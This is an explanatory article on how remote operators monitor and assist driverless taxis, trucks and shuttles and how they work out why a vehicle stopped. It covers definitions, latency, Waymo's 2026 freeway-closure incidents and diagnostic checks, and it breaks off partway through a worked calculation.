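# Remote monitoring of driverless vehicles: how human operators find out why a vehicle stopped

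## What remote operators of driverless vehicles do

Companies that run driverless taxis, trucks, shuttles and delivery vehicles keep remote operators in distant control rooms. These operators watch, advise or, more rarely, drive the vehicles. Most of their work starts when a vehicle stops or meets something on the road that its software cannot resolve alone.

The robotaxi developer Motional (2026) described an ordinary stop in a letter to US senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies how they use remote operators. A robotaxi slowly approaches a pick-up point where cones or temporary signs have changed the usual flow of traffic. It comes to a controlled stop and sends the control room a request, information about the scene and a proposed plan. An operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to pass a blockage in the outer lane. The car's software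 checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment and carries it out only if the path is clear. If the operator cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operators mostly answer questions sent by the car. In one example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches roadworks with an odd arrangement of cones, and the operator confirms which lane the cones close. Waymo wrote to Markey that a reply takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before the reply arrives.

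### The vehicle's side of the stop

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the terms commonly used in this field. The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task for a sustained period. That task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

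An ADS drives only within its operational design domain, the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers built it. SAE International gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only on specified roads. A brief lapse in these conditions does not necessarily take a vehicle out of its domain. For example, if lane markings fade for a short stretch, an ADS may continue by using its map or following the vehicle ahead.

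When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and at Levels 4 and 5 the ADS must be able to reach this state without human help. Driverless services depend on this ability because a remote operator may be busy or the connection may fail. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request goes unanswered.

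How safe the stopping place must be is less settled. As most people use the term, a car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing has reached a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asked whether a car stopped in an active traffic lane has also reached one. SAE International's wording allows for this, since the automated driving system (ADS) may stop in its current path, depending on the failure and the surroundings. The two situations are very different for a control room because other traffic has to get around a car stopped in a lane.

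A vehicle may stop because of a real obstacle, such as a closed lane, or a false obstacle, which is an object that the ADS reports in its path but that is not there or does not matter. It may also stop because of a system fault, which is a failure in its sensors, computers, software or mechanics, or in the cloud services it depends on. The operator has to work out which of these caused the stop before answering.

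### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote monitoring means watching a vehicle's state and surroundings from a distance without directing it. Remote assistance means giving the automated driving system information or advice while it continues to drive. Remote driving means controlling the vehicle's motion directly.

SAE International defines remote assistance as help that responds to an event and lets a trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of its examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The ADS still performs the whole driving task. A remote driver, by contrast, brakes, steers, accelerates or changes gear in real time, and has authority to overrule the ADS. In the standard's example,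 a campus delivery vehicle parks itself at the roadside after a failure, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, adopted SAE International's definition of assistance and built guidance around it. Its best practice, AVSC-I-04-2023 (AVSC, 2023), defines a "trigger" as a circumstance that exceeds what the ADS can handle and prompts a request for assistance. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) lists the kinds of help the consortium had in mind. An assistant may confirm or change a planned manoeuvre or path, classify an unknown object, temporarily relax a driving rule, or change the zones open to the vehicle, for example after an emergency closes an area.

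Whether a remote operator advises or controls a vehicle affects both the risk from latency and who is responsible for avoiding collisions. Latency is the time a message takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator. A late steering command can cause a crash, whereas an ADS that is still driving can discard late advice. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that under the best practice the vehicle alone remains responsible for safe operation. The assistant is not expected to notice a danger and step in. In Koopman's view, frequent requests for help are therefore a matter of cost, and the hazard is a vehicle that needs help but keeps driving without requesting it.

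*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) compares remote assistance with remote driving for trucks that drive mostly on highways between freight depots. Hans and Walter argue that because an assistant cannot take over the driving, the truck must first stop, which may hold up traffic. A remote driver, they argue, can take over while the truck is moving and drive it along a long stretch without lane markings. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, and the comparison is based on reasoning rather than trials. The claim about stopping also fits some services better than others. Motional says that its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they request help, but Waymo says that its ADS may send a request even when it can confidently proceed.

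### Where the boundaries are unclear

In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed standards and research and found the same terms used for different tasks. For instance, "remote management" covers driving, monitoring and assistance in a document before a United Nations working party, while some researchers use it only for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching vehicles and talking to passengers.

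One way to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving is by how the vehicle uses the operator's input, rather than by what the operator does. An automated driving system (ADS) processes information in three stages. It senses, which includes locating the vehicle, identifying objects and predicting their movement. It plans a behaviour, a path and a speed. Then it acts through the controllers that move the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if the vehicle uses their input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes to the controllers.

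Under this test, using a steering wheel and pedals does not necessarily make a remote operator a driver. Suppose a car stops because it has classified a shadow as an obstacle, and an operator uses a wheel and pedals to "drive" straight over it. The car could use those movements as information that the road is clear, and then drive on by its own plan. Shi and colleagues argue that this would be assistance, even though a visitor would think the operator was driving.

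Outsiders seldom know enough about a vehicle's software to tell whether its operators are driving it remotely or only assisting it. Tesla lets its operators "nudge" a car forwards or backwards over a short distance and, as a last resort, take direct control at up to 10 mph. Direct control is remote driving by any definition. The nudge could be remote driving or assistance, depending on whether the car's planning software can still refuse or change the command. The same uncertainty applies to a tool with which Waymo staff could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at fixed steering angles. Waymo says that it has no remote drivers, and that as of February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training.

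Monitoring is even harder to classify. The AVSC makes it a separate category, defined as "continual oversight of vehicle operation from beyond line of sight". Shi and colleagues treat it as part of both assistance and driving, because they hold that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and how to react. The British Standards Institution, or BSI (2023), counts a person as a remote driver if they watch the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. An employee who watches a shuttle's cameras, ready to press a stop button, would therefore probably be a monitor to the AVSC and a driver to BSI. Shi and colleagues would class the same employee as an assistant, provided that the ADS itself carried out the stop. In 2025, Wolf and a different group of co-authors had suggested a separate category, "remote intervention", for such commands.

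A more important disagreement is about what happens after the operator gives advice. If an operator tells the ADS that it may drive through an area where it has detected an object, the ADS may ignore that object, which weakens its protection against collision. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that the operator must keep watching until the vehicle has left the situation that its ADS could not handle. SAE International's example of the empty bag is such a case. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that assistance is never critical to safety, because an operator who mistakes a solid object for a bag makes the vehicle less likely to brake for it.

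Definitions also differ in smaller ways. BSI's definition of remote assistance includes help for passengers and other road users, which SAE International's leaves out. A United Nations group drafting rules for automated driving could not agree on how to define "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a later proposal was to explain that the two terms were never meant to differ.

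### Who does the work

Companies have different names for remote operators. Zoox calls them "TeleGuidance tacticians", Aurora "remote assistance specialists" and Waymo "Remote Assistance agents". The Waymo agents' simplest task, checking whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning, has little to do with traffic.

More serious events go to senior incident staff. Waymo's Event Response Team, which works only from the United States, responds to collisions, speaks with police and riders, collects data for reports to regulators and arranges towing. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo car after about 30 seconds. While in contact with the company, the officer needed nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car manually into a parking garage.

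A customer-service agent looks after the passengers. Some companies combine this job with remote assistance, and others keep the two separate. Tesla's operators answer riders' calls over a two-way audio link, while Motional's operators see the outside of the car but have no access to cabin cameras or sound.

The field crew travels to a vehicle to inspect, move or recover it. At Waymo, Roadside Assistance staff do this work, retrieving a car manually when it cannot resume driving.

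SAE International defines dispatching a driverless vehicle as putting it into service by engaging its ADS, after checking that it is ready for the road. One person may both dispatch and assist vehicles, but the standard treats these as separate functions. A dispatcher decides where and when a vehicle goes, while an assistant helps it past difficulties on the way.

It is an open question how far a control room should divide these jobs. In a non-binding paper, the French Ministry for Transportation suggested that one person should have all the information and controls needed for a decision about an immediate danger. It puts the time for such a decision at about one second, which is too short for two people to avoid contradicting each other over the same vehicle. Colleagues can handle conversations with passengers, police and road authorities. This reasoning is based on the position of a driver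 facing a hazard, but the AVSC says a remote assistant is not in that position.

These people may work for different employers. The vehicle maker (the company responsible for the vehicle and its ADS) may hire a separate ground-operations company to run depots and to charge, clean, recover and sometimes monitor the vehicles.

### From the safety driver to the control room

Remote operators took over part of the work of safety drivers, who rode in test vehicles, watched the road and the system, and could take the wheel. According to its application to run driverless vehicles, Waymo had put cars without test drivers on the roads of metropolitan Phoenix by about 2018, while a separate fleet still carried them. Costlow (2019), in *Far and Away*, reported that a shuttle at Texas A&M University was among the first on public streets to replace the person on board with one in an operations centre.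 At the time, start-ups such as Phantom Auto and Designated Driver were setting up centres where remote drivers constantly watched for trouble.

The early remote operator was in effect a safety driver working from farther away. In *Remote operation of CAVs*, researchers at the British transport laboratory TRL deduced the role's duties from those of the safety driver and the test assistant, both of whom observe the vehicle continually. Formal definitions came later. SAE International announced in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that the revised J3016 had added terms for remote support, and the AVSC's best practice followed in November 2023.

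The large robotaxi companies have been moving away from constant monitoring. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle and only respond to requests. Tesla operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car when software assigns it to them. Zoox still describes its tacticians as monitoring the fleet, though they take no part in a car's decisions until it sends a request. The problems operators help with have also changed. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and steering round things.

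Most of the public evidence on this work comes from robotaxis, but other vehicles rely on it too. Aurora specialists advise trucks on problems such as an unusual road closure. At May Mobility, which provides driverless transit, agents approve or suggest driving choices that may take a vehicle beyond its pre-approved behaviour. Remote staff also support delivery robots on pavements and driverless tractors at airports, which travel at much lower speeds. The airport tractors use roads closed to the public.

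## What the operator sees and when

A remote operator who takes a request may know nothing beforehand about the vehicle or the street it is on. How well they can judge the situation depends on what the vehicle sends and how old that information is when it reaches the screen.

### The display

Zoox told Markey that its operators can see what the automated driving system (ADS) detects, including sounds, and its planned next action. Video shows the street, while the detected objects and planned path show how the software has interpreted it. If the ADS has marked an object in a lane that looks empty on video, the operator has a first clue to why the vehicle stopped.

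Other data describe the vehicle's condition. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) collected a control centre's tasks from 21 earlier works and from experts in the field, because they found few sources on how companies build these systems. They say an operator has to understand a situation quickly from video, vehicle data and maps. Monitoring covers the vehicle's status, its interior and the traffic around it. The table lists the main items that may reach a control room.

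| Item | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Camera video | What is in the road and what people there are doing |
| Objects the ADS has detected | What the software has registered as being in the way, and what it has missed or misread |
| Planned path | Where the vehicle will go if the operator approves |
| Stated reason for the stop | Which question the operator has to answer |
| Speed and position | Whether the vehicle is moving, and whether it is in a traffic lane, a junction or a safe place |
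| Fault codes | Whether a sensor, computer or mechanical part has failed |
| Battery charge | Whether the vehicle can wait, or still reach a depot |
| Doors | Whether an open door is keeping the vehicle where it is |
| Connection quality | How far to trust the video, and whether a reply is likely to arrive in time |
| Cabin audio and video | Whether anyone is inside, and whether they need help |

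None of the seven companies gave Markey a complete list of this kind, but their letters show some of the differences. Tesla's cars send video, audio and telemetry (readings such as speed and position). Tesla operators are trained to read the car's "vitals", and they can lock or unlock its doors and reboot its systems. May Mobility's agents see driving choices that the vehicle proposes. Waymo's requests come in distinct types, and its software passes each one only to an agent certified for that type.

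How much operators can see of the cabin varies widely between companies. Waymo's checks for passengers and dirt presumably require some view of the interior, whereas Motional's operators get no cabin feeds. This protects passengers' privacy, but Motional's operators cannot see a passenger climbing out and have to learn of it from a colleague or another signal, such as a door sensor.

Two people in the same control room may also see different things. Wolf and colleagues distinguish the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time, from the fleet manager, who watches many. In their scheme, the fleet manager handles error messages and battery charge and passes driving problems to an operator. This keeps the operator's screen simple, but the operator could be watching the video without seeing the fault code that explains the stop, unless the fleet manager passes it on.

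Companies record these sessions, so an investigator can later check what an operator was shown. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool. May Mobility records its agents' screens throughout their shifts but does not keep the vehicle's raw data after a session ends.

### Answering requests or watching vehicles

Waymo, Tesla and Aurora use event-driven assistance, in which an operator joins only after a request. At Waymo, an operator's next request may come from any other car in the fleet.

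With continuous monitoring, a person watches specific vehicles the whole time they are in service. China's remote safety officers work this way, as did operators at the early remote-driving start-ups.

The main argument for waiting for requests is that human attention is limited. Most driving is uneventful, and people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. Wolf and colleagues recommend that help normally begin with a request from the vehicle rather than with something an operator notices while monitoring. They also cite earlier researchers who argued that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because each task takes too much concentration. Event-driven work also lets a small pool of operators serve many vehicles, and if one of Waymo's centres has an outage, software can send its requests to another.

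An operator who connects only after the vehicle requests help hasn't seen what led to the stop. Someone who had been watching the car might have seen workers laying out the cones, or a delivery driver leaving the van that now blocks the lane. The strongest reason for continuous monitoring is that the operator can also act before the vehicle sends a request. It makes most sense where a company has few vehicles, or where the vehicles are new to an area and nobody yet knows which situations they misjudge.

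Some arrangements fall between the two. Wolf and colleagues require an operator to keep watching when the operator's help takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain, which may include crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction. Zoox's operators monitor the whole fleet but help only on request. Zoox did not explain in its letter what operators should do if they notice a car in trouble that has not requested help, so it is hard to tell how much protection the monitoring adds.

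### Vehicles that do not recognise their own trouble

Event-driven assistance works only if the vehicle detects that it has a problem. Waymo's ADS sends requests even when it could confidently continue, which helps when it detects some ambiguity but not when it is wrong and detects none.

Waymo's difficulties with closed freeway lanes in 2026 are the best public evidence of this weakness. The company described the earliest cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times, five of them on a single day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction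 zone* (2026), a passenger on Highway 101 that month said the car went through the cones and immediately sped up.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) reported at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

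These three are probably the cars that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless vehicles, found in a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. However, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) gives the DMV's date as 5 November, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places the event in the week that began on 9 November.

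In a later incident, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had previously allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

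On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other hand signals from police officers and others directing traffic. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had solved the hand-signal problem before it filed. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

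At least some of these cars probably failed to request help, but no official account establishes this. In its earlier filing, Waymo wrote that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, and a car cannot request help with a closure it has not recognised. For the Bay Area cars, Waymo gave two possible causes. One is the same failure of recognition, and the other is that the ADS gave too much weight to avoiding different hazards on the freeway. A car with the second fault may have detected the cones but still treated the closed lane as the better choice, so nothing would have prompted it to request help.

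Waymo did not state in that filing whether any car contacted an operator before or after it entered the roadworks. In its November statement, the DMV described where the cars went but also did not address whether they contacted an operator. As part of the summer remedy, Waymo made changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone, which suggests the company thought its operators had been able to do too little at that point.

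A person watching each car might not have kept it out of the closure either. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so the person would have had only a few seconds to notice the cones, decide the car was about to make a mistake and intervene, possibly while watching other vehicles. Stopping the car in a fast lane would have created a new danger. Monitoring the fleet as a whole looks more useful, because someone who saw the first car enter a closure could have kept later ones off that road. Waymo pursued a similar aim with its other changes in June, which made it easier to identify planned roadworks in advance.

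The same weakness has appeared on ordinary roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In April, an empty car encountered impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit. A rule for sending requests needs the vehicle both to detect a problem and to assess how serious it is, and slowing down shows only that it has detected something unusual.

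### Latency

The picture is already slightly old when it reaches the operator, and the operator's reply takes time to travel back to the vehicle. The usual latency figures leave out the time a request waits for a free operator and the time that person needs to understand the scene.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses latency figures that several companies gave in their letters to Markey or in later correspondence. The table also shows how far a vehicle would travel during each delay.

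| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 2 mph | Distance at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres (median) | 150 ms | 0.1 m | 0.7 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad (median) | 250 ms | 0.2 m | 1.1 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 0.1 m | 0.4–0.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 0.4 m | 2.2 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.2 m | 0.9 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
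| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 ms | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |

The distance a vehicle travels during a delay is its speed multiplied by the length of the delay. At 10 mph a vehicle moves about 4.5 metres per second, so it covers 1.1 m in 250 ms. The table uses 2 mph, the speed at which Waymo's tool moves a vehicle off a fast road, and 10 mph, Tesla's limit for direct control. At 65 mph, a vehicle travels more than 7 m in 250 ms.

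The figures are only roughly comparable. A median does not show the slowest connections, and companies may have defined "worst case" differently. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Tesla's would be the most useful, because its operators may take direct control.

Waymo argued that network distance matters much more than geographic distance, and pointed out that its two US sites have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that overseas latency is two-thirds higher than domestic latency. Both points are sound. Light in optical fibre takes about 55 ms to travel the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines, so geographic distance explains around half of the extra 100 ms. Within the United States, geographic distance adds too little latency to show up in rounded figures.

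In remote driving, latency adds to the operator's reaction time. Suppose a child steps out in front of a car moving at 10 mph, latency is 250 ms each way, and the operator takes one second to react. The car travels 6.7 m in the 1.5 seconds before the brakes receive the command. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

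Delay matters less when an operator advises the ADS than when an operator drives the car remotely, because the ADS keeps driving and checks each suggestion when it arrives. In a video that Waymo mentioned to Markey, an operator suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. The car follows the suggestion once the road is clear. A remote driver would have had to see the cyclist in time.

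Markey's office is not convinced that this makes latency harmless. It notes that many of the vehicles pull over when they lose contact with their operators, and takes this as evidence that they depend on timely human information. They do need that information to complete some trips, but their ability to pull over unaided is some evidence that they don't need it to avoid a crash. Still, the office is right that the argument that latency is harmless assumes a vehicle can always find a safe place to stop without help, and the freeway incidents show that a vehicle can misjudge the road around it.

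Stale video is most dangerous when the ADS cannot interpret what has changed. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the operator's picture was out of date. That should hold when a pedestrian has walked into the planned path, because the sensors can detect a person there. It is less certain when a road worker turns a sign from "slow" to "stop", or a police officer raises a hand, while the path stays clear. If the vehicle asked for help because it could not interpret the worker or the officer, it cannot use its own interpretation to correct the operator's answer.

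An operator's answer may be out of date by the time it reaches the vehicle, and the operator's thinking time usually adds more to this risk than network delay does. A pedestrian walking at normal speed moves about 35 cm in 250 ms, but 7 m in the five seconds an operator might spend studying the scene. A frozen picture is hard to notice because a still image of a quiet street looks much like live video. To guard against poor connections, Tesla's cars check link quality before accepting a command, May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Waymo tells its operators to escalate if latency becomes significant. None of these measures would stop an operator from promptly sending an answer that was correct when they began studying the scene but no longer is.

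## Working out why a vehicle stopped

On a control-room screen, a vehicle stopped by a fallen tree can look much like one that stopped because its computer failed or its passenger is asleep. A response that suits one of these causes may be useless or dangerous for another.

Companies say little about how operators work out why a vehicle stopped. Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo all told Markey that their detailed procedures were confidential, and few operators have described the work in public. Any account of the order in which operators check things therefore has to combine documented practice with inference.

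### What can stop a vehicle

Most stops need no diagnosis, because driverless vehicles routinely stop at red lights, in queues and at pick-up points. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services in the state, separates these from "stoppage events" in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). In a stoppage event, vehicles "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". Someone can only tell the two apart if they know that the vehicle should be moving. A car may wait behind a parked van because its software has mistaken the van for the end of a queue, and its data would then show an ordinary wait.

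A vehicle may stop for a real obstacle, such as debris, a crowd or a line of cones, or for a false one created by its sensors. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and glass can misdirect them. If a pulse bounces off a glass wall onto a person and returns by the same route, the software may place a second, "ghost" person behind the glass. In tests for *Ghost-FWL* (2026), an object detector mistook 67.9% of such reflections for pedestrians. Filtering the lidar signal reduced this to 1.34%. The tests used a research detector trained on a public dataset, so they do not measure how often glass stops a commercial robotaxi.

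Some vehicles stop even though their sensors have detected everything correctly. The automated driving system (ADS) may be unable to interpret the scene, or the only way forward may break a traffic rule. Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023) gives the example of a car that could get past only by crossing a lane divider, which its software does not allow. Obinna Asinugo, a Motional product manager, said that a stopped car is usually "just confused by the environment" and working out which option to take. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists judgements that companies may leave to operators, including what a person directing traffic means by a gesture and whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars were still encountering situations for which they had no scripted response,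 as the company expanded to 15 US cities.

System faults range from a flat tyre to a crashed computer. A blocked or dirty sensor is best treated as a fault too, even if it may only need cleaning. The effect of a lost connection varies by company. Motional's cars stop in a safe position if they lose contact during a support session, whereas Waymo's can drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over.

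The remaining causes are collisions and interference by people, such as passengers leaving doors open and crowds or police officers surrounding cars. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a rider in Los Angeles, Ditto Kasendar, who woke to find firefighters opening the robotaxi's door and asking if he was OK. In a case like that, the car may be working properly and the road ahead may be clear.

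These causes can overlap. For example, dirt on a lens may register as an object. If an operator tells the vehicle to ignore the object, the lens is still dirty, and the vehicle may stop again at the next corner.

### How common each cause is

Of the seven companies that wrote to Markey, only Motional gave a breakdown of what its operators help with. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

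Although these figures are shares, they still imply a steep fall in the number of obstacle requests. Suppose that in 2022 Motional's operators handled 100 interactions over a certain distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, a 6% share in 2026 would mean fewer than one obstacle interaction over the same distance. For the number of obstacle interactions to stay at 90, the other interactions would have had to grow about 140-fold.

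Motional didn't say what makes up the other 94%. In 2022 a request almost always meant that something was standing in the road, and an operator could usually confirm this with a quick look at the video. An operator who still began with that assumption would now be wrong most of the time.

In 2019, Waymo vehicles on test drives handed over to a trained human 110 times in 1.45 million miles, according to Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021). Of these handovers, 61 involved perception, such as a failure to detect an object correctly. The article gives the example of a novelty trailer shaped like a dog, which software may register as an animal even though it is travelling down a motorway at speed.

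Official statistics won't soon show why driverless vehicles stop. Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, the California DMV receives separate reports on system failures and on immobilised vehicles (California DMV, 2026). Its *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has fields for how long the vehicle stood still, what the company tried and how the vehicle left. It has no field for the cause, which a company can give only in a free-text narrative. Anyone who wants to count causes will have to read the narratives, and companies may describe similar stops in different words.

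### The order of checks

The table lists eight checks in a practical order, starting with quick ones that the others depend on. "Documented" means that a company, researcher or draft standard describes operators or software making the check. The overall order and most of the signs are inferences.

| Check | Points to a real obstacle | Points to a fault | Points to neither | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
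| Is the stop expected? | Other traffic is stuck or steering round something | Other traffic passes freely in the same lane | Red light, queue or pick-up | Documented |
| Is the link alive? | Live video and fresh data | Data missing although coverage is good | Weak mobile signal at that place | Documented |
| Are there fault codes? | None | A code that appeared just before the stop | An old code for something unrelated to driving | Documented |
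| What does the ADS report? | A steady object in the planned path | An "object" that moves with the vehicle, or a missing sensor | A question about a rule, sign or gesture | Documented |
| Does the video agree? | The object is visible where the ADS places it | One camera is smeared, blurred or dark | Someone is directing traffic | Documented |
| What do riders and others report? | Something in the road | A warning message, noise or smell | A sleeping rider, an open door or a crowd | Inferred |
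| Have other vehicles stopped? | Only those at the same place | Many, in different places at once | None | Inferred |
| Has this spot caused stops before? | Stops began there recently | This vehicle has also stopped elsewhere | Vehicles have stopped there for months | Inferred |

This order changes if the vehicle reports a collision or the video suggests one. The operator's first task is then to find out whether anyone is next to or under the vehicle before it moves again.

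**Expected stops.** An operator can rule out a normal wait by comparing the vehicle's position with the traffic signal, the queue and the trip plan. Motional's operators begin work when a car "stops and doesn't resume forward". Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a sequence in which the operator connects to assess the situation only after the control room has received, checked and confirmed the vehicle's notification.

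**The link.** Every later check depends on data sent over the link between the vehicle and the operator. Before a Tesla accepts a remote command, software checks the link and the health of the car's systems. A Chinese draft standard has a similar sequence, in which remote safety officers inspect the console, then the network connections of the console, the management platform and the vehicle, and then the vehicle's own condition. *Drafting Notes to the Operating Standard for Robotaxi Remote Safety Officers* (China Academy of Transportation Sciences, 2025, in Chinese) explains this sequence and draws on a survey of practice at Baidu, DiDi, Pony.ai and WeRide.

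The draft requires these checks at the start and end of a shift. Using them when a vehicle stops is an inference, but the same order makes sense because a frozen console can make a moving vehicle look stationary. Fresh timestamps and moving traffic on the video rule out a dead link, but a cloud service that the vehicle uses for something else, such as assigning trips, could still have failed.

**Fault codes.** In the Chinese draft, the vehicle tests its own tyre pressure, battery and in-car equipment. The officer only has to confirm whether anything is abnormal and, if so, request a different vehicle. Wolf and colleagues also list assessing the vehicle's condition as a task at the start and end of monitoring. An absence of fault codes rules out only the faults that the vehicle can detect.

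*Interactions Between Vehicle And Teleoperations System* (Lockwood, Gogna and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from Zoox, gives the most detailed public description of what the ADS's own report might contain. It describes a vehicle that drives inside a corridor with virtual edges. Software estimates how likely the vehicle is to get past whatever lies ahead. If that confidence falls below a threshold, the vehicle sends a request with sensor data. The operator can widen the corridor, accept or decline a proposed path, or reclassify the object and instruct the vehicle to ignore it.

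Low confidence doesn't identify a cause, since fog, a hand signal and a mattress could all produce it. The object's classification is more useful because the operator can compare it with the video. A patent application shows what a company's engineers had in mind, not necessarily what its operators use, although this one is consistent with the display that Zoox described to Markey.

Mutzenich and co-authors, whose research Royal Holloway summarises, describe an operator who reviews the reason for a stop through the vehicle's cameras and sensors, then confirms that the vehicle may proceed. If the object appears on video where the ADS reported it, a false obstacle is very unlikely. Video that doesn't show the object is much harder to interpret, as the calculation below shows.

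**People at the scene.** Riders can notice a smell, a noise or a person just outside the cameras' view. Operators who cannot hear the cabin, such as Motional's, would need a colleague to ask the riders. Bystanders and emergency workers can also help. California law, as published by FindLaw, requires a telephone line for emergency officials that a remote operator must answer within 30 seconds. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents where stopping was not enough to make a vehicle safe. It found that in many of them, first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. No company has said that its operators routinely question people at the scene to find the cause of a stop, so this step is an inference from the channels that exist.

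If many vehicles stop at the same time in different parts of a city, as robotaxis have done in San Francisco and Wuhan, the cause is probably something they share, such as a cloud service, a software release or a power cut that has knocked out traffic signals. An operator who handles one request at a time may be slow to notice this pattern, so it makes sense for software or a supervisor to look for it and tell all operators at once. The California DMV's form records whether several of a company's vehicles blocked lanes within 50 metres of each other, which would capture a local jam but not a failure spread across a city.

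Companies log remote sessions, so they could show an operator earlier stops at the same location. Repeated stops by different vehicles at one spot suggest a problem with the place, such as a map error or a reflective shopfront, while repeated stops by one vehicle in several places suggest a problem with that vehicle. This history can also mislead operators, who may dismiss a real person as a false detection because the shopfront behind them has caused false detections for months.

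An operator cannot work through all eight checks by hand in the few seconds that Waymo gives as its average reply time. Software presumably completes the early checks before the request appears on the operator's screen, leaving the operator to compare the ADS's report with the video. This saves time, but the operator then depends on the software having correctly ruled out the other causes.

### When the ADS reports an object and the video looks clear

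If the ADS reports an object in its path and the operator sees an empty road, the object may still be real. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that 95% of 2,000 such reports concern real objects. The video fails to show a real object 5% of the time, perhaps because the object is dark, low or close to the vehicle. When there is no object, the video shows a clear road 95% of the time.

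| | Reports | Video looks clear |
|---|---|---|
| Object is real | 1,900 | 95 |
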